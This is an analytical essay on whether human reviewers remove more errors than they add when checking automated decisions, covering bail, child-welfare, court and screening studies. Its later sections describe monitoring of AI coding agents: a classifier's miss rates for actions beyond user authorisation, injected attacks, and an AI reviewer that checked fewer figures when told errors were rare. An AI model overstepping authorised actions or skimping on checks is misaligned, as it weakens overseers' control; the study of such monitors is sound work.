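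People followed the AI more often when it gave reasons, especially when it recommended rejecting an entry. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the revised paper as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. The explanations led people to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have let through. They also made people less likely to correctly go against the AI, which the paper calls a "productive override".

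The finding about decision quality is less settled than the finding about agreement. In 2025 the team reported that both groups with AI help had outperformed people working alone. The benchmark was also a panel's opinion of early-stage projects, formed before anyone knew which would succeed. Still, the result is a warning for work such as insurance review, where a doctor may receive a recommended refusal with well-written reasons for it.

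*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) reports a large experiment with explanations of varying persuasiveness. Here too, the explanations made people rely more on the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they didn't meaningfully improve accuracy over showing the AI's prediction alone.

Accuracy can rise while the review gets worse. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and an explanation makes people follow it ten percentage points more often, whether the AI is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by eight points, but their catch rate falls by ten. An employer who measured only accuracy would think the explanation had improved the review.

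The evidence from medicine is also mixed. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which doctors and laypeople looked at images, and says that explaining an AI's recommendation may do more harm than good in some situations. The fraud analysts at the online retailer felt more certain with explanations but did not perform measurably better.

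Explanations are more useful when they make the recommendation easier to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, so people accepted the AI's answer. The researcher Helena Vasconcelos argues that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. This may be why linking the invoice file to its source looked promising. The reviewer could check one specific fact, and the screen showed no argument for either answer.

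Even a useful explanation has no effect if the reviewer avoids it. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had people act as loan officers who could see an AI's predictions and the reasons for them. The Harvard Business School AI Institute says participants readily used the predictions but avoided explanations that might have revealed a conflict between fairness and their own financial reward.

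## Whether reviewers remove more errors than they add

Since accuracy can rise while reviewers catch fewer errors, a better test of a review step is to compare the final decisions with those the machine would have made alone. If p is again the machine's error rate, h the catch rate and f the false override rate, then

accuracy of the machine alone = 1 − p

accuracy after review = 1 − p + p·h − (1 − p)·f

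Net error correction is the accuracy of the reviewed decisions minus the accuracy of the machine alone, so a study that reports both accuracies measures it even if nobody counted the overrides. Many studies only compare people who have the machine's advice with people who don't. That shows whether the advice helps people, but not whether their decisions are more accurate than the machine's own.

### A fault in a child-welfare tool

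In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether a call about possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scores the risk from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that database queries had sometimes returned zeros in place of facts about a family's history, so staff had seen some wrong scores.

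De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural experiment, because staff had seen wrong scores about real children that researchers could not ethically have shown them on purpose. They recalculated the scores and compared calls that had the same displayed score but different correct ones. If staff had relied on the score alone, they would have investigated these calls equally often.

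Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Staff investigated 57% of the calls that the software wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all calls with that label.

Staff overrode 43% of the wrong labels and 34% of all labels. To remove more errors than they added, they had to be right in more than half of their overrides, which would require at least 40% of all labels to be wrong. The true share was probably lower, since most displayed scores were right or nearly right. But this calculation overstates how often the software was right, because it counts every correctly computed label as a correct decision. The score is a risk estimate, and staff may have good reasons not to investigate a high-risk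 family, such as having recently investigated them.

The investigators' findings are therefore better evidence. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but only 15% of the others. Staff had picked out calls that the software underrated and where help turned out to be needed. The study can't show how many children staff wrongly left uninvestigated, or whether staff did better overall than the correct scores alone would have.

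Besides seeing the score, staff heard the call and could look up hundreds of facts about the family in the county's records. These entries were correct even when the software had read them as zeros. Staff had also done the job before the software was in use.

Some scores differed because facts about a family changed after the call, for example when a different person became the suspected abuser. If an investigation uncovered such facts and they raised the recalculated score, staff would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the zeros did.

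### Default judgments in Los Angeles

If someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, but the court must still check that the documents support the claim. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to review each case file, which averages 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a judgment and found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented it, such as a debt too old to sue over.

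In a random sample of 92 requests, six had such a defect, but the court rejected none. With only six defective requests in the sample, this is consistent with a true catch rate of up to about 40%. The attorneys were reviewing creditors' requests rather than a machine's decisions, but the result fits what we would expect from reviewers with so little time.

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The assistant recommends an answer for each legal requirement and quotes the passages that support it. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case.

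| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Net error correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the debt is too old | 78% | 87% | 88% | +1 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | +1 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | +3 |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | +1 |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | −2 |
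| Average of all seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% | +1 |

The AI helped the students much more than they helped the AI. The students removed a net of about 10 errors per 1,000 checks, which Worledge and colleagues did not find statistically significant. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, so they were not passive. If the AI is wrong in about 73 of 1,000 checks, catching half of those mistakes removes about 36 errors. For the net reduction to be only 10, the students must have added about 26 errors by rejecting correct recommendations.

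A careful review can also add many errors in a court that currently rejects nothing. Students working alone caught 73% of the serious defects but also wrongly found one in 18% of the valid cases. Students using the AI caught 82% and wrongly found one in 9% of the valid cases. If 40 out of 1,000 requests had serious defects, students using the AI would stop about 33 bad judgments and 86 good ones. That is worthwhile if a wrongful judgment does at least 2.6 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, which may well be true because a judgment can lead to wage garnishment. However, these catch rates come from only 11 defective cases.

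### Judges who overrule a risk score

US bail judges disagree with software far more often than most of the reviewers in earlier sections. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. When judges there decide whether to release a defendant before trial, the law allows them to consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The 62 judges overrode 18% of the software's recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

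Courts have the same selective-labels problem as lenders, because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the court's more or less random assignment of judges. A very lenient judge releases nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among the defendants released is close to what it would be if everyone below that score were released. The researchers extrapolated from such judges to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did.

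On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Both release the same number of people, so each additional released defendant who commits misconduct also means one more person in jail who would not have committed any. The judges released 83% of defendants, so per 1,000 cases they made about 20 more mistaken releases and 20 more mistaken detentions than the algorithm would have, for a net error correction of about −40.

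Most judges did worse than the algorithm, but an estimated 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and in cases that looked similar on paper, so an override log would not have identified them. They had a similar number of years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

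The two groups seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable change in misconduct. These differences are only suggestive, because 10% of 62 judges is about six people, and the estimates are too imprecise to identify them reliably.

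### When the judge has a different goal

An override can look like an error because the reviewer is pursuing a different goal from the one the software was designed for. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing people convicted of non-violent felonies, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to spare low-risk offenders prison. The score still influenced judges, since offenders who scored just low enough to get such a recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it. But overall imprisonment of non-violent offenders did not change, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

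Judges were often lenient towards young offenders, whom the software rated as high-risk. If sentences are judged as predictions of reoffending, this leniency adds errors. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, and a judge who does so may know that the offender is likely to reoffend. If judges had followed the software completely, the likelihood of imprisonment for young offenders would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. It actually rose by 4 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the results of strict adherence as mixed, with less imprisonment overall but longer sentences for the young.

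Having a different goal doesn't justify every override a reviewer makes. In the courts where the score had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. An organisation has to decide which of the reviewer's reasons it accepts before it can count such overrides as errors removed or added. Bail judges are easier to assess because the law gives them a single goal.

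### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation. The judge chose between release without payment and cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

Judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in about 70% of cases when they did not see it and 76% when they did. Seeing it did not significantly change how often they imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved well, or released someone who then misbehaved. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the first field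 trial of its kind. They conclude that risk scores have had at most a modest effect on judges so far and see no sign that judges rely on them too much.

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, even the best result in that range was significantly worse than the judges' performance. In this county, the judges apparently corrected more errors than they added.

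This study and the one of bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and judges imposed it in about 25%. Only 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so anyone who imposes cash bail less often will make fewer mistakes by that measure, even without telling dangerous defendants from safe ones. The Dane County judges may have improved on the tool mainly in this way. Angelova and colleagues removed this advantage in the mid-Atlantic study by comparing each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people.

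### Students and recruiters who adjusted good advice

Letting people adjust a machine's answers can make them more willing to use it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova asked 292 students to predict other people's results in a maths test from short profiles. The students could get advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers told them both were equally accurate. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer, and seven percentage points more often when they could adjust it.

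The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate, although the drop was not statistically significant for advice from the model. The students also adjusted advice that was far off less often, and by less, than advice that was slightly off, so reviewers who behave this way do little to correct large errors.

If being able to adjust a model's answers leads more people to use it, the added use could in principle make up for some bad adjustments. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and people working alone are right 80% of the time. If 66% of people use the model without changing its answers and the rest work alone, overall accuracy is 86.6%. If allowing adjustments raises the share who use the model to 73%, overall accuracy improves only if the adjustments lower those users' accuracy by less than about one percentage point.

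Recruiters did much more damage in an experiment with two AIs of different quality. Dell'Acqua's main concern in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is that people make less effort when the AI is good, so a less accurate AI might produce better results overall. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins draws a different lesson from the same experiment. The better AI was right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time. Recruiters with the worse AI neither improved nor harmed its results.

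With the better AI, the recruiters added 110 more errors than they removed per 1,000 decisions. They must have overridden at least about 13% of its correct recommendations, and more if they caught any of its errors. So they weren't accepting everything, though they may have been inattentive. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by psychologists, reports that human involvement tends to reduce an AI's accuracy when the AI is better than people at the task.

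### Too few overrides and too many bad ones

The opposite failure is to keep accepting the machine's output after it has clearly become worse. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool that recommended whether US immigration officers should detain or release people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, although the tool now made that recommendation much more often. Supervisors also overruled more of the officers' decisions to release.

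Officers and supervisors should have questioned some of these recommendations, unless the people arrested had suddenly become much more dangerous. The bail judges, by contrast, questioned many recommendations and were usually wrong to do so.

The numbers below show why the same advice cannot help both kinds of reviewer. They assume 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors removed | Errors added | Net | Net if the reviewer overrides twice as often |
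|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides too little | 5% | 0.1% | 5 | 0.9 | +4 | +8 |
| Overrides badly | 50% | 10% | 50 | 90 | −40 | −80 |

Encouraging a reviewer to disagree more often reduces errors if their overrides already remove more errors than they add, and increases errors if they add more than they remove, provided that the new overrides are as good as the old ones. Reviewers who remove more errors than they add need time, information and permission to look for errors. Those who add more need better judgement, or a rule that limits overrides to cases where the reviewer has information the system lacks.

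The second reviewer catches ten times as many errors, but is the better choice only if a missed error does at least about twice as much harm as a false override.

### When reviewers help

Researchers have tested some of the conditions that might explain these results and inferred others. Time is among the better tested, and in Swaroop and colleagues' alien experiment, people followed a larger share of the bad advice when they were under time pressure. The Los Angeles students had more time than the court's attorneys and rejected far more cases, but they also had a checklist and knew they were in a study, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of time.

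The evidence on whether feedback improves accuracy is mixed. In Green and Chen's experiment, telling people the outcome after each case made them less accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that laypeople predicted reoffending relatively well in a study that gave immediate feedback and considerably worse in studies that did not, but the studies also differed in other ways. Bail judges rarely get useful feedback on their decisions to detain, because they never see what a detained defendant would have done if released.

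Public scrutiny seems to change how often judges override the software, but not to improve their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

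Independent information probably matters most, because a reviewer who has only the machine's information can improve on its decisions only by using the same facts better. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions did not make professional radiologists more accurate, on average, unless they also received contextual information about the patient. The evidence from the child-welfare staff and the better bail judges also suggests that independent information helps, but nobody randomly varied how much information they had. The weaker judges show that extra information can also make decisions worse if the reviewer can't tell which facts matter.

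Reviewers also seem to do better when the error is visible in the file. Someone who reads that a family has a long history of abuse can see that a score based on no history is wrong. A law student can check whether a quoted payment date appears in the creditor's records. A bail judge has no document showing which low-risk defendant will miss a court date. This explanation fits the studies well, but none of them varied how visible the errors were while keeping the task the same. The Los Angeles experiment tested the assistant as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the quotations contributed.

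The role of expertise is the least certain. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that the hotline staff caught errors partly because they had learned to judge calls without a score. Staff who joined later have always worked with a score, and the study doesn't show whether they would notice the same mistakes.

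## Changes that raise the number of errors caught

Expertise takes years to build, but an employer can change a reviewer's queue within days. One way is to plant errors in it.

### Seeded cases

Seeded cases, which contain planted errors, may raise the catch rate as well as measure it. Reviewers miss rare errors partly because they expect almost none, so seeded cases should make them more willing to believe that an output is wrong.

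Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested seeding with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. Each student went through 250 displays without feedback, and another 250 with 50 seeded displays added. After each seeded display, the screen showed whether there had been a T and where. With seeding, students found more of the real Ts, whether the seeded displays came in one block or were scattered through the session. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, but students took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no T.

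In a later experiment with 32 students and two possible targets, T and O, seeding raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%. But when all the seeded displays contained the same letter, students improved only at finding that letter. Eye tracking suggests this happened because seeding led students to look first at letters that resembled the usual seeded target, without making them look at more letters. So an insurer that plants only refusals with a wrong diagnosis code can't count on its doctors to catch more refusals that overlook a test result.

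The last experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that seeding works by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback on every case tends to make people stricter about reporting a target, so an employer would probably do better to give feedback only on seeded cases.

An older method concentrates the seeded cases in bursts. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe a 2007 experiment in which people searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a weapon. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags, half of them with a weapon, and gave feedback only during the bursts. The share of weapons people missed was no higher in the ordinary bags than in the bursts. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts were the only one of the project's seven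 remedies that raised detection, but they also raised false alarms. The airport screener study mentioned earlier, *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), also used a burst, and its benefit lasted into the next set of bags. But Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen cases.

If seeding only makes people more willing to report an error, it also makes them reverse more correct outputs. Suppose the ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. Adding 1,000 seeded errors raises the share of wrong outputs to 10%. A reviewer who adjusts to that share catches 46 of the real errors instead of 10, but reverses about 177 correct outputs instead of 5. That is about five more correct outputs reversed for each additional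 real error caught, and the reviewer also has 10% more cases to check.

Chen and Howe hoped that seeding could replace double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. In their laboratory version, each image had one first reader instead of two, and readers spent the time saved on seeded images. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In an experiment with tumour-like shapes, participants found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at distinguishing images with targets from those without. In another experiment, which used letters, participants took 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear, up from 13.5, so reading the same number of images took more work. Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial, though with only 14 first readers in each experiment, they could have missed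 a modest improvement.

### Fake threats at airports

The largest body of data on seeding comes from airports, where software projects fake threats onto 1 to 4% of baggage X-rays. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores on the fake threats predicted how well they detected real prohibited items that undercover testers tried to carry through. This supports using seeded cases to measure performance, but it doesn't show how much the fake threats improved performance.

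Scores need many seeded cases before they mean much. After about 100 fake threats per screener, the reliability of the scores was 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. With k times as many cases, a reliability of r rises to

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Buser and colleagues cite advice that reliability should be at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, if the result has consequences for an individual. By this formula, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 fake threats and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. At the airport's seeding rate of 2.9%, a content moderator who reviews 900 videos a day would see 100 seeded videos in four days. A reviewer who reads 35 files a day would need about 99 working days to see 100 seeded files.

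Seeding also costs time at the checkpoint, since a screener who finds a fake threat has to inspect the same X-ray again without it.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the test cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport. They judged that 34% either had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Most of these images showed loose items in a tray. For packed bags, the share was only 8%.

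This probably doesn't ruin the test. Screeners at that airport found 88% of the fake threats. Even if they found every unrealistic one because it looked fake, they must have found about 82% of the others. Screeners at work may recognise fewer than 34% of the threats as fake, because the raters knew that every image contained a fake threat and said that only 14% looked artificial in general.

Fake case files could have the same weakness, for example if they are tidier than real ones. An insurer could instead plant real refusals that were overturned on appeal, with the names changed. But that would mostly train its doctors to find the kinds of error that patients appeal.

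### Fewer and better chosen reviews

Seeding adds to a reviewer's workload, which could itself make them miss more errors. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models someone who reviews an AI agent's actions and becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. If ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

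With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 100% of dangerous actions in the first 25 requests, 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

In the simulation, software gives each of 125 actions a risk score. It sends those above a threshold to the reviewer and allows the rest. Raising the threshold lets more dangerous actions through unseen, but leaves the reviewer fresher for the others. The table compares the best threshold with sending everything:

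| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent at the best threshold | Dangerous actions let through at that threshold | Dangerous actions let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending fewer actions helps only because the risk scores are somewhat able to identify dangerous ones. If the software chose at random, each extra review would have at least a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action, so sending everything would be best. With a capacity of 25 and dangerous actions spread evenly, the reviewer would catch about 48% of the dangerous actions by reviewing everything, and 41% by reviewing a random 64% of all actions. An organisation that shortens its queue without a good way to choose cases will catch fewer errors, even if its reviewers are less tired.

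These results come from a simulation that used an assumed fatigue curve and no human reviewers. Turan says a study of real reviewers would be needed to confirm them. In the simulation, a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The simulation also includes no breaks, and two-thirds of its actions are dangerous, a far larger share than in ordinary work.

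Choosing the cases well also requires agreement on what is dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in three roles. It called 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. Choosing a threshold therefore partly means deciding how much risk to accept.

### An answer recorded before the machine's

A reviewer who has to record an answer before seeing the machine's cannot simply accept it. Ghanem describes the benefit in terms of errors that get past both the machine and its checker. Let b be the chance that the machine gets a particular case wrong, and t the chance that the reviewer would miss that error. Averaged over all cases, the share of outputs that are wrong and get through is

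E[b·t] = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is an average and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the reviewer tends to miss errors in the same cases that the machine gets wrong.

Suppose half of the cases are easy and half are hard. The machine errs in 1% of the easy cases, and the reviewer misses 10% of those errors. In the hard cases, the machine errs 9% of the time and the reviewer misses 70% of the errors. Multiplying the average error rate (5%) by the average miss rate (40%) gives 20 missed errors per 1,000 cases. The true number is 32, because most of the machine's errors are in the cases that the reviewer also finds hard.

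Ghanem argues that reviewers who read the machine's verdict first are no longer independent of it, so they share more of its mistakes. Hiding the verdict prevents only these additional shared mistakes, because some files would mislead anyone, with or without the verdict.

The gains from answering before seeing the recommendation have varied across experiments. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien experiment, answering first reduced the share of bad recommendations that people followed by 5 percentage points, or by 15 under time pressure. In Green and Chen's loan task, it improved accuracy only slightly.

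The fraud analysts at the online retailer took about 6 to 15 seconds longer per purchase without the software's score, which gives a rough idea of the added time. A reviewer who must then compare the two answers would need more time.

Letting reviewers overrule the machine whenever they disagree with it can add more errors than it removes. Suppose the machine is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases and the reviewer in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree about 140 times. The reviewer will be right in 45 of those cases and the machine in 95, so always accepting the reviewer's answer would double the number of errors from 50 to 100. The organisation could instead send the 140 cases to a second reviewer. The machine is wrong in 32% of them, so its errors would not be rare among the cases the second reviewer sees.

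Breast screening in Victoria, Australia, works much like this, except that a second radiologist takes the machine's place and a third settles disagreements. The laboratory evidence on double reading is mixed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a study in which double reading significantly reduced misses. Chen and Howe cite another in which the second person tended to miss the same targets as the first, so two people can make the same mistakes even if they never see each other's answers.

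### An automated first reviewer

Software can also do the first review, as when banks automate alert triage. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode checks commands in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about commands the first flagged.

Anthropic tested it on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders:

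| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage allows nearly all of the harmless actions that the first stage blocked, but it also allows some harmful ones. If 10 in 10,000 actions were harmful, the first stage alone would stop about nine of them and block roughly 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would stop about eight harmful actions and block 40 harmless ones. A mistaken block usually causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason and tries a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

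With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreaching actions could be between about 8% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

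Automated reviewers also catch more errors when they have better information. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave its automated reviewer, a classifier, more context, such as whether a code repository was public. In a second set of attacks, which Anthropic had not seen, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it would previously have missed, but missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

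### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is harder to interpret. It covers only users who allowed Anthropic to use their data. A grading model rated harm from 0 to 10, with 7 or more counting as serious, and separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Auto mode also had a lower rate of unrequested harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

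These percentages depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose that, per 100,000 sessions, they flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions per 100,000, and auto mode would lose its advantage.

Anthropic was also grading its own product, using a model. Most of the harmful actions left in auto mode sessions were allowed by the classifier, often because it misjudged what the user had agreed to. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would count those actions as requested and make auto mode look safer than it is. Ghanem cites evidence that AI models rate their own output more highly when judging, and that their errors become more alike as they become more capable. Different models, or programs that apply fixed rules, could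 provide a more independent check.

AI reviewers can also skip checks when they expect few errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI model checked short reports that another AI had drafted, each with nine figures from company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per report. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the reports, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate.

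### How many clean audits are enough

Audits of a random sample correct few errors themselves, but they can show which decisions no longer need a reviewer, who can then spend the time on riskier ones. Suppose auditors check k decisions and find no errors. If the machine's true error rate were q, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − q)ᵏ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q, this chance must be no more than 5%:

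(1 − q)ᵏ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

k ≥ ln(20) / (−ln(1 − q)) ≈ 3/q

because ln(20) is almost exactly 3, and −ln(1 − q) is close to q when q is small. For an error rate of 1%, the rule gives 300 clean audits, and the exact formula gives 299. Lijo credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The acceptable error rate depends on the consequences of an error. In Lijo's main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, correcting it takes ten, and a missed error causes 600 minutes of work later. Checking is then not worthwhile if the error rate is below 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. It takes 352 clean audits to show that the rate is that low.

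A good machine can easily fail this test, since one with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 audits. If the auditors find one error, they need about 470 audits in total, with no other errors, to support the same claim. They can't keep restarting the count until they get 299 clean audits in a row, because even a machine that errs more than 1% of the time will eventually produce such a run.

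The rule holds only if auditors catch every error in their sample. If they catch only 60%, showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 500 clean audits. An organisation therefore has to know its auditors' catch rate, which it can measure with seeded cases.

### More time and easier disagreement

Extra time should help most when reviewers have very little of it. Lijo assumes that if an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

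1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find it. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer catches 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so each additional five minutes adds less than the last. This is a theoretical curve, and it doesn't apply to errors that the reviewer wouldn't recognise however long they looked.

The field evidence on giving reviewers more time per case comes from patent examiners, who were not reviewing automated decisions. They seemed to make better decisions on secondary drug patents when they had two more hours per application.

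Forcing people to wait helps less than giving them time they want to use. According to Chen and Howe, a forced delay prevents slips in simple searches, but longer search times don't reduce misses in difficult ones. A countdown before the "approve" button becomes active might therefore stop some accidental approvals, but it probably won't help a user who can't tell what a command does.

The best evidence for making disagreement easier is the randomised experiment with Credit2B's customers. Late payments fell further among lenders who got a slider for changing the recommended credit limit. Because the slider made overrides easier but didn't remove a penalty for them, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an insurer or a job centre stopped penalising reviewers for overrides.

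Employers can also reward reviewers for finding errors, and seeded cases make this easier because the right answer is known. The caseworker in the earlier example needs 1,250 minutes of checking to find one error if 1% of decisions are wrong. If the employer planted enough errors to raise that share to 5%, and gave credit for each error found, the caseworker would earn a credit for every 250 minutes of checking. Buser and colleagues report that some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores on fake threats. Those scores count only the threats found, so under a similar scheme reviewers could earn the reward by overriding every decision. To prevent this, the employer would also have to seed correct decisions and deduct credit for overriding them.
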